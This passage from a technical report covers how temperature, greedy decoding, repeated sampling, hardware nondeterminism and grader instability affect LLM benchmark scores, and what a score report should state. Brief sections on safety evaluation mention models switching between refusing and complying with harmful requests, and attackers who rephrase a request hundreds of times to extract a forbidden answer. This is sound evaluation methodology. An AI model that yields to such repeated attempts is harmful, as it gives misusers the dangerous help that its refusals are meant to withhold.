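Larger benchmarks gave steadier scores, as the formula predicts. On HumanEval, the best and worst of 128 runs were 11 points apart for GPT-4-Turbo and 27.5 points apart for Yi-1.5-9B. But four of the seven HumanEval figures are above the ceiling, three of them clearly, and so are two of the GSM8K figures. Something besides independent sampling must have varied between those runs, and the paper doesn't identify it.

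Zhang, Cai and Chen's results contain a similar anomaly. They collected 50 answers per item at T=0.7, and Llama 3.1 8B's best and worst runs on MMLU-Pro were 10 points apart. With more than 12,000 items, independent sampling would produce a gap of about 2 points at most. Comparing the observed spread with this limit is an easy way to catch such faults, which could come from the software that runs the model or marks its answers.

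The problem is worse for reasoning models, because people usually sample from them and often test them on contests with 30 or 40 problems. Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025), who trained such models from public data in *Light-R1*, saw scores for the same model differ by more than 3 points between runs with 16 or fewer answers per question. Chance alone can produce differences of about this size, since on 30 items with a success probability of 0.5, the difference between two 16-answer averages has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. With 64 answers per question, Wen and colleagues came within 0.3 to 1.5 points of the published AIME 2024 scores of four models.

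Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine open reasoning models 20 times each, using a different random seed (the number that starts a random number generator) for each run. The text of the paper gives a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Since 15 points is above the ceiling on the standard deviation for a test of 30 or 40 items, the upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. In the paper's results table, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are mostly between 2 and 8 points.

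Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning. The starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs. Open-RS2, a version with further training, averaged 31.3%. The gap of 2.6 points is smaller than its standard deviation of about 2.9, so it is too small to show an improvement. Another version, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0%, and its gap from the starting model is more than three times the standard deviation of that gap. Most of the trained versions of this model showed no significant gain on the six mathematics benchmarks in the study. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks with at least ten seeds.

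### The case against lowering the temperature

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce these swings, "unless the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature". He gives two examples of what can go wrong.

Both use true/false questions that the model answers with a single token, so greedy decoding rounds each success probability exactly to 0 or 1.

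In one example, the questions' success probabilities at T=1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. At T=0, half the questions have a success probability of 1 and half have 0. The variance between answers to the same question falls to 0, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4.

In the other example, the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, so the average is 2/3. Three quarters of the questions have a probability above 0.5, and greedy decoding gets all of those right. The average score therefore rises to 3/4, and the variance between questions grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

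The table gives the variances before division by the number of questions.

| Success probabilities at T=1 | Temperature | Average score | Between questions | Between answers | Total for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/27 | 5/27 | 2/9 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

When the probabilities run from 0 to 1, a single greedy run and a single sampled run are equally precise. With 100 questions, each estimates the model's average over the whole pool with a standard deviation of 5 points. Repeated sampling can reduce this to 2.9 points, but repeating the greedy run doesn't reduce it at all. The greedy score looks more reliable only because rerunning the test doesn't reveal its error.

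When the probabilities range from 1/3 to 1, one greedy run has a slightly lower total variance than one sampled run. But its average is about 8 points higher than the model's success rate at T=1, and adding questions to the benchmark doesn't reduce this error. Taking two sampled answers per question lowers the variance to 7/54, below the greedy run's 3/16, without shifting the average.

Longer answers don't follow the rounding rule exactly, but lowering the temperature still clearly shifts average scores, sometimes up and sometimes down. In Zhang, Cai and Chen's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.5% greedily and 71.1% by sampling on IFEval. On MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning problems, it scored 24.8% greedily and 29.0% by sampling. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower temperatures made their reasoning models' scores steadier but also lower. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved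 some averages by up to 15 points, which is more than the run-to-run noise that lowering it was meant to remove.

### What repeated answers can achieve

Miller's remedy is to leave the temperature alone, collect K answers to each question and average them. In his example with probabilities from 0 to 1, this multiplies the variance of a single run by

(1 + 2/K) / 3

The factor is the variance with K answers, 1/12 + 1/(6K), divided by the variance with one, 1/4. Two answers per question remove a third of the variance, four remove half and six remove five ninths. Extra answers can remove at most two thirds, because the variance between questions remains. They stop being worthwhile once the average answer variance divided by K is much smaller than the variance between questions.

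If the model answers with a single token and the software reports token probabilities, evaluators can score the question by the probability of the correct token instead of sampling. This removes all the variance between answers. It doesn't work when the model writes a chain of thought first, because the final answer depends on which reasoning the model happened to produce.

Real benchmarks differ in how much they gain from repetition. Zhang, Cai and Chen published standard errors for a greedy run and for the average of 50 sampled answers per item. A standard error is the estimated standard deviation of a score, here including the luck of the draw in questions. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were:

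| Benchmark | Items | Standard error, greedy | Standard error, 50 answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 756 | 1.82 points | 0.98 | 46% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 21% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,187 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 20% |
| IFEval | 541 | 1.92 | 1.64 | 15% |

Unlimited repetition would reduce the standard error by 42% in Miller's example, so MuSR roughly matches that example. The model has a middling chance of success on many MuSR problems. The other benchmarks have more items that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right.

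Code can behave like these other benchmarks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou (2026) measured both parts of the variance for a range of models on a code benchmark. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The uncertainty in the score therefore comes mainly from the limited number of problems, and writing new ones may help more than rerunning the old ones.

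Zhou also works out the best number of repeats when new problems cost money. It is the square root of

(average answer variance × cost of a new problem) / (variance between questions × cost of an answer)

For Zhou's median model, the average answer variance is about a third of the variance between questions. If writing and checking a new problem costs 100 times as much as generating an answer, the best number of repeats is about six, though slightly more or fewer would barely change the precision. Zhou therefore sees the main benefit of repetition as measuring both parts of the variance, which takes only two or three runs.

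Ten answers to each of 30 questions are not 300 independent observations, because answers to the same question share its difficulty. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) illustrates this with reruns at T=0, which would all be identical, yet a naive test would count each as new evidence. In Zhou's data, an interval that pooled all the answers was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for describing performance on the existing ones. The correct method is to average the answers to each question and then calculate the standard error from those averages.

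Evaluators can also save runs by repeating mainly the small benchmarks, where repeats matter most. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse*, in autumn 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the 30 problems of AIME 2025 ten times but the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro only once.

Miller recommends comparing two models by subtracting their scores question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and the subtraction cancels this shared difficulty. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the same variance, and there is no variance between answers to the same question, this halves the variance of the difference compared with treating the two tests as unrelated. Miller gives the reduction as a third, but by his numbers the variance falls from 1/6 to 1/12. The method requires no extra sampling or change of temperature.

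Sampling repeated answers can also help identify faulty questions. Zhang, Cai and Chen looked for GSM8K problems where at most 10% of Llama 3.1 70B's 50 answers were correct but the answers mostly agreed with one another. They found 18 and, after reading them, judged that 44% were ambiguous or had a wrong official solution. In a single greedy run, all 18 would have looked like ordinary failures.

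### When one greedy run is good enough

Miller's objection applies only if evaluators want to generalize from the questions in the benchmark to others like them. A company may instead have 200 customer requests that its system must handle, and want to know whether a software update broke any of them. The variance between questions is then irrelevant, because no other questions matter. Greedy decoding produces little or no variance between answers to the same question, so a changed result probably comes from the update.

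A tight budget can also justify greedy decoding. With only one answer per question, a greedy run is about as precise as a sampled one and easier for others to check. But its score may differ from the model's average under sampling, and a single run cannot measure the difference.

The simplest case is a system that decodes greedily in actual use, because the shift in the average is not an error there. The variance between questions is still larger than it would be under repeated sampling, but it is a real property of the system.

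### Why temperature 0 still varies

All of this assumes that greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, but it often doesn't, because the logits can change slightly between runs.

Computers store most fractions and large numbers with a limited number of digits, a method called floating-point arithmetic, so the sum of several numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 also gives 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such additions for each token.

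Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the calculations a model uses to generate text normally add numbers in a fixed order, and that repeating one on the same input gives exactly the same result. The common explanation for why the order varies, that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence, is therefore mostly wrong.

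The order of the additions changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests that a server processes together. To keep the chip busy, the software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can neither see nor control. The resulting tiny differences in the logits can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied. Greedy decoding then picks a different token, which can change the rest of the answer.

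Thinking Machines Lab prompted a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T=0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 gave it as New York City. After the researchers changed the software to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

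That repeatability slows the software down. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. SGLang's version also accepts a seed for each request, which makes sampled answers repeatable at temperatures above 0, so getting an exactly repeatable result doesn't require greedy decoding.

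The number format also affects greedy answers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran a 1.1-billion-parameter model in two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. The model's greedy answers were always identical within one format, but only 41% were identical across the two. A published greedy score may therefore be hard to reproduce on another machine, even if the original laboratory gets the same result every time.

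Long chains of thought give such differences more chances to change the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of up to 9 points on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 6.3 points for the same model with ordinary sampling, so greedy decoding was no steadier across setups than sampling was across seeds. The variation almost vanished in FP32, which is more precise but needs twice the memory.

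For shorter answers, T=0 usually removes most of the variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeatedly gave models harmful requests and recorded how often they switched between refusing and complying. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 5.1% at T=0 and 23.6% at T=1.

### Graders that change their minds

A model that grades answers also has a temperature setting. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, a safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. aisev did not set a temperature for its grader, so the provider applied its default of 1. For borderline answers, the pass/fail verdicts over 20 identical runs disagreed up to about half the time.

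Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variance but didn't eliminate it. Tamba made 690 calls to graders from two providers, under five sampling configurations. Even with top-k set to 1, which forces greedy decoding, one or two of the seven borderline items still received different verdicts on different runs. Seven items chosen for being borderline aren't enough to establish how common this is overall, but the verdict on one such item could decide whether a developer releases a model. Some graders, such as Claude Opus 4.7, have no temperature setting, so evaluators who use them can't reduce the variance this way.

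How much T=0 reduces run-to-run variance depends on the grader. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a 2026 comparison of two OpenAI graders, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran a much larger test at T=0. Four graders compared stored answers from ten models with a reference model's answers, and repeated every comparison ten times. The table shows how often two runs of the same comparison gave different verdicts.

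| Grader | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Most of Gemini's changes in verdict came from a minority of close comparisons. On Arena-Hard, it gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. For the rest, two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time.

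These changes largely averaged out over hundreds of questions. With Gemini as the grader, the top three and the top five contained the same models in all ten runs. Sonnet 4.5 was a less consistent grader, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

Ayyagari also separated the grader's variance from the variance between questions. Ten ranked models form nine neighbouring pairs, and with Gemini grading Arena-Hard, the data couldn't reliably separate the models in six of them. The number would still have been six if Gemini had been perfectly consistent, but it was three when the questions were held fixed and only the grader's verdicts varied. A more consistent grader would therefore have done little to improve the ranking, which needed more questions.

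Lowering the temperature seems less risky for a grader than for the model under test. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had models mark essays at T=0.7 and at T=0. Sampling accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated marks, depending on the grader, while the average mark changed by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. Graders that were too harsh or too lenient were so at both temperatures, and averaging more of their marks improved precision without reducing the bias.

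## Which temperature an evaluation should use

The right temperature for a benchmark depends on what evaluators want to learn from the score. They may want to predict how a model will do in ordinary use, find the most it can do, or compare it with other models. A temperature that suits one of these aims can produce misleading scores for another. The providers of several leading models no longer let anyone change the temperature.

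### What each aim requires

To predict how a model will perform in ordinary use, evaluators should run it at the settings its users will have. For a company's customer-service assistant, these are the temperature, truncation rule and prompt of the finished product. If nobody has chosen a temperature, the provider's default applies. A suitable score is the average success rate of single answers, or reliability if one wrong answer in ten would be unacceptable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to approximate real prompts and tasks as closely as practical.

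To find the most a model can do, evaluators should search for its best settings and allow it many attempts. They should fix the number of attempts before tuning the temperature, because the best temperature often changes with that number, as it did for Codex. Pass@k is a suitable score if the user could recognize a correct answer. If not, evaluators should score the answer that a realistic method, such as majority voting, would pick.

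Evaluators comparing models should set every model's temperature by the same rule. The rule could be to use one temperature for all models, each model's default, or the best temperature found for each model after the same amount of tuning.

### Why a shared temperature can favour one model

Using a single temperature for all models is the simplest rule and the easiest to check, but it favors models that happen to do well at that temperature. Orly and colleagues showed on LiveCodeBench that a low temperature can reduce the number of problems solved far more for one model than for another.

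Using each model's default temperature or the one its developer recommends avoids this problem but gives whoever sets it control over part of the test. A developer could recommend whichever value scored best on popular benchmarks. There is little sign that developers' choices inflate scores much in general. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, compared its GPQA results with the scores developers published for models released between 2023 and 2025, and most agreed closely.

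Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch believes that different settings caused the gap but couldn't identify which ones, partly because people who report benchmark scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature.

A comparison isn't fair if other settings differ, even when the temperature is well chosen. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond, which use different prompts and have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences weren't statistically significant, so the settings may have had a modest effect or none.

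The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, can affect scores more than temperature does. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes problems in real programs, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Tuning on separate questions

Evaluators who try several temperatures and report the best result will usually overstate the model's ability. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 questions, whatever the temperature, and evaluators run it once at each of six temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. Each score has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the best of the six will average about 62%, which is 12 points too high because of luck. Collecting 16 answers per question at each temperature would reduce the overstatement to about 3 points.

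In this example, evaluators could remove the error by running the same questions again at the chosen temperature. That isn't always enough, because a temperature can suit the questions in a benchmark without suiting others like them. To detect this, evaluators need to test the model on questions they didn't use to choose the temperature.

The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

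- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for reading the model's answers and trying things out by hand;
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, for choosing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, which evaluators leave alone until they have made every choice.

The Network describes testing on the questions used for tuning as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. It treats the percentages as a rule of thumb because the number of questions in a set matters more than the set's share of the total.

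Dividing the benchmark this way makes the final score less precise. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions. For a model that gets 75% right, the standard error of a single run would be about 6 points on those 50, compared with 3 on the full set. Evaluators who tune only the temperature probably don't need such a large tuning set and could keep more questions for the final test. Orly and colleagues found that a temperature chosen for one group of questions usually worked nearly as well for another, so a slightly wrong choice does little harm. Evaluators who also rewrite prompts or build tools have more ways to overfit.

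METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, applies the same principle in its guidelines for bringing out a model's abilities. Evaluators improve the agent on a development set and then score it on a test set. They may correct spurious failures, which don't reflect the model's ability, even during the final test. They should try in good faith to fix real failures on the development set, but leave any that remain. Under such a rule, evaluators who saw a model looping at a low temperature could raise the temperature during development, but they couldn't search for a new temperature each time a test question went wrong.

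### Why safety evaluators fear a low score

A company that underestimates how well a model writes marketing copy may buy a worse product. If a safety evaluator makes the same mistake about how well a model finds security holes, a developer may release the model without adequate safeguards. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes avoiding such underestimates a key priority. Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities that a simple query may not reveal. AISI's methods include better prompts, access to tools, and generating several answers and choosing the best. AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times the computing power.

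A single greedy answer is poor evidence that a dangerous ability is absent, and a few sampled answers aren't much better. If a model fails a task in all ten samples, its success rate could still be as high as 26%, since ten failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time at that rate. Ruling out a success rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 failures. Someone who can make 300 attempts with a 1% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

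This suggests that evaluators could allow as many attempts as the attacker they have in mind would make, under the same conditions. They would then miss the ability only as often as that attacker would fail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), draws the same distinction between evaluations that concern a single attempt and those that concern people who ask for the same thing in hundreds of different ways to get a forbidden answer.

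Attackers also differ in what they can do with many answers. UK AISI considers how well each type of attacker can write prompts and judge outputs, and how much computing power they can afford. Pass@100 may fairly measure the risk from a skilled programmer who can test a hundred pieces of attack code automatically, but it would exaggerate the risk from a novice who can't.

The range of temperatures worth testing depends on how people get access to the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it at any temperature, so evaluators should test several. If the provider fixes the temperature, a test at that value covers what outside users can do by sampling. It doesn't cover the developer's staff or anyone who steals the weights, who can change the temperature.

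### Evaluators' actual settings

Official guidance doesn't prescribe a temperature. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft on automated benchmarks for public comment, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network, which built on that draft in July 2026, asks evaluators to document and justify their temperature, top-p and top-k, run several trials per question, and combine the results in a way that fits their purpose. For example, evaluators might use average accuracy to assess typical use and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

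Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, uses the default temperature of each model's API, the rule that best fits the aim of predicting ordinary use. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and on a set of AIME problems, and 8 times on the hardest MATH problems. It then shows one standard error on either side of the average.

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI instead takes a model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Picking the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upward, as tuning on the test questions does, though the bias is small if each score is precise.

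Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the temperature to 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. It also lists "identical conditions" for all models, including temperature settings, as a principle. This isn't literally true under the rule, because non-reasoning models get a greedy score and reasoning models get a sampled pass@1. The rule comes closer to giving each type of model a suitable setting, and it roughly matches the evidence on single attempts, in which non-reasoning models usually did better with greedy decoding and small reasoning models did slightly better at 0.6.

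Artificial Analysis varies the number of repeats with the size of the test. In the current version of its index, models answer each of the 40 problems in CritPt v2, a hard science test, five times and each of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond once. Most scores are pass@1 averaged over the repeats. Artificial Analysis scores a separate test, AA-AnalystAgent, by reliability, counting a task only if the model succeeds in all five attempts.

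Liquid AI's *Evaluation Methodology* uses T=0.6 with no fixed seed, so that every attempt is a separate sample.

METR builds the success rate into its main measure, the time horizon. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of completing a task from the time a human expert would need (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, so readers can see how much the result depends on the reliability required. To calculate margins of error, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. This avoids treating repeated attempts at one task as independent evidence about others.

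Developers sometimes change the number of attempts between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, reports that Anthropic has switched between averaging 5 and 10 trials on GPQA, and that OpenAI went from 64 answers to 8 in majority voting on AIME between its o1 and o3 models. The change in voting matters more because the number of votes affects the expected score as well as its precision. Comparing a score from 64 votes with one from 8 therefore mixes the model's improvement with the effect of changing the number of votes.

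### Providers withdraw the temperature setting

Google Cloud strongly recommends leaving the temperature of its Gemini 3 models at the default of 1. It warns that lower values may cause "looping, or degraded performance", particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. Google gives no measurements, but the warning is consistent with the looping that Pipis and colleagues found in open reasoning models. An evaluator who set the temperature to 0 to make results repeatable would be testing Gemini 3 at a setting Google advises against.

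Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on July 21, 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model ignores any custom temperature, top-p or top-k, and the defaults are 1, 0.95 and 64 respectively. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove these settings from their requests.

Anthropic withdrew the temperature setting with Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on April 16, 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Descriptions of what happens to a supplied temperature conflict because the result depends on how the request is sent. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that its own interface returns an error for any value other than the default on Opus 4.7, later Opus models and Sonnet 5. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores the setting for Opus 4.7 without returning an error. Anthropic also reminds developers who relied on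 T=0 for repeatability that T=0 "never guaranteed identical outputs".

OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a table compiled by users on the company's forum. The table lists one exception, GPT-5.2, which accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". The reseller APIYI tested GPT-6 Astra and found that the official routes reject a temperature, while another route it sells accepts one but ignores it.

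| Model | What happens to a custom temperature |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | Accepted, but Google recommends 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, through Anthropic | Rejected |
| Claude Opus 4.7, through OpenRouter | Ignored |
| GPT-5.2 | Accepted with reasoning effort "none" |
| GPT-6 Astra, through official routes | Rejected |

A model that ignores the temperature setting is more likely to mislead evaluators than one that rejects it. If the setting is ignored, an evaluator who requests T=0 and T=1 will collect two sets of answers at the same temperature, and may conclude that temperature makes no difference when it never changed.

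An evaluator can turn off GPT-5.2's reasoning by setting its effort to "none", then measure its behavior at several temperatures. This isn't a good substitute for testing the model with reasoning on, because the results may not apply when it reasons at length.

### What evaluators can still change

When a provider fixes the temperature, evaluators can still repeat questions to measure sampled pass@1, pass@k and reliability at that setting, but they can't measure a greedy score. If a table gives greedy scores for some models and single sampled answers for others, its entries are different quantities. Accepting the default temperature is the only rule that works for every model.

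Losing control of the temperature may not greatly reduce pass@k. The default for Gemini 3.6 Flash is 1, and in the LiveCodeBench data T=1 was at or near the best temperature for 512 attempts for Mistral and GPT-OSS 20B. Both are much smaller than the leading models, so they offer only a rough guide. Nobody outside the companies can now compare temperatures on the models that reject or ignore the setting.

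Reasoning effort, which affects how much a model thinks before it answers, is the main setting that providers have left open. Gemini 3.8 Flash has three levels, Claude Opus 5 has five, and GPT-5.6 has six, from "none" to "max". The Network notes that higher effort generally improves performance at a higher cost, though the benefit depends on the subject. But Anthropic warns that Opus 5 can overthink simple tasks at maximum effort, so the highest level isn't always best.

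Evaluators with a fixed compute budget may have to choose between more effort per attempt and more attempts. Suppose one high-effort answer takes as much compute as four low-effort ones, and is correct 30% of the time, while each low-effort answer is correct 10% of the time. The high-effort answer is clearly better if there is no verifier. But four low-effort attempts have a 34% chance of including a correct answer, so they are slightly better if a verifier can pick it out.

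The same effort level can mean different amounts of thinking in different models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level, and the default level is medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Opus 5. An evaluator who doesn't set the level therefore compares Opus 5.5 at medium with Opus 5 at high. This fairly compares what users get by default, but it doesn't show which model can do more. Reporting the number of tokens used, or the cost, would make the comparison easier to interpret.

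A limit on output length can also hide a model's ability at high effort. On Opus 5, the limit covers both the reasoning and the visible answer, and Anthropic suggests starting with 64,000 tokens at the two highest effort levels. If the limit is too low, the model reaches it before answering, and the benchmark marks the question wrong, much as it would if the model got stuck in a loop.

### What a report should state

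ISED asks evaluators to publish the purpose of a test, the model version and settings, and a confidence interval. It gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, for which the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that gets 87 right isn't clearly better. (Overlapping intervals don't prove that the models are equal, however, and comparing them question by question can reveal a difference that the intervals hide.)

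The interval also depends on which questions the score is meant to cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A report of a benchmark score should therefore state:

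- the aim of the test, and whether the use it represents involves one attempt or many;
- the exact model version, the provider or software that ran it, and the prompt and tools;
- the temperature and truncation settings, and whether the evaluators chose them, accepted the defaults or had no choice;
- the reasoning effort, the limit on answer length, and the share of answers that hit the limit;
- the number of answers per question, and whether the score is greedy accuracy, sampled pass@1, pass@k, reliability or a majority vote;
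- which settings the evaluators tried, and which questions they used to choose between them;
- the margin of error, and whether it applies to these questions alone or to others like them;
- the grader and its settings, and how often it changes its verdict on the same answer, which Tamba recommends reporting alongside the scores.
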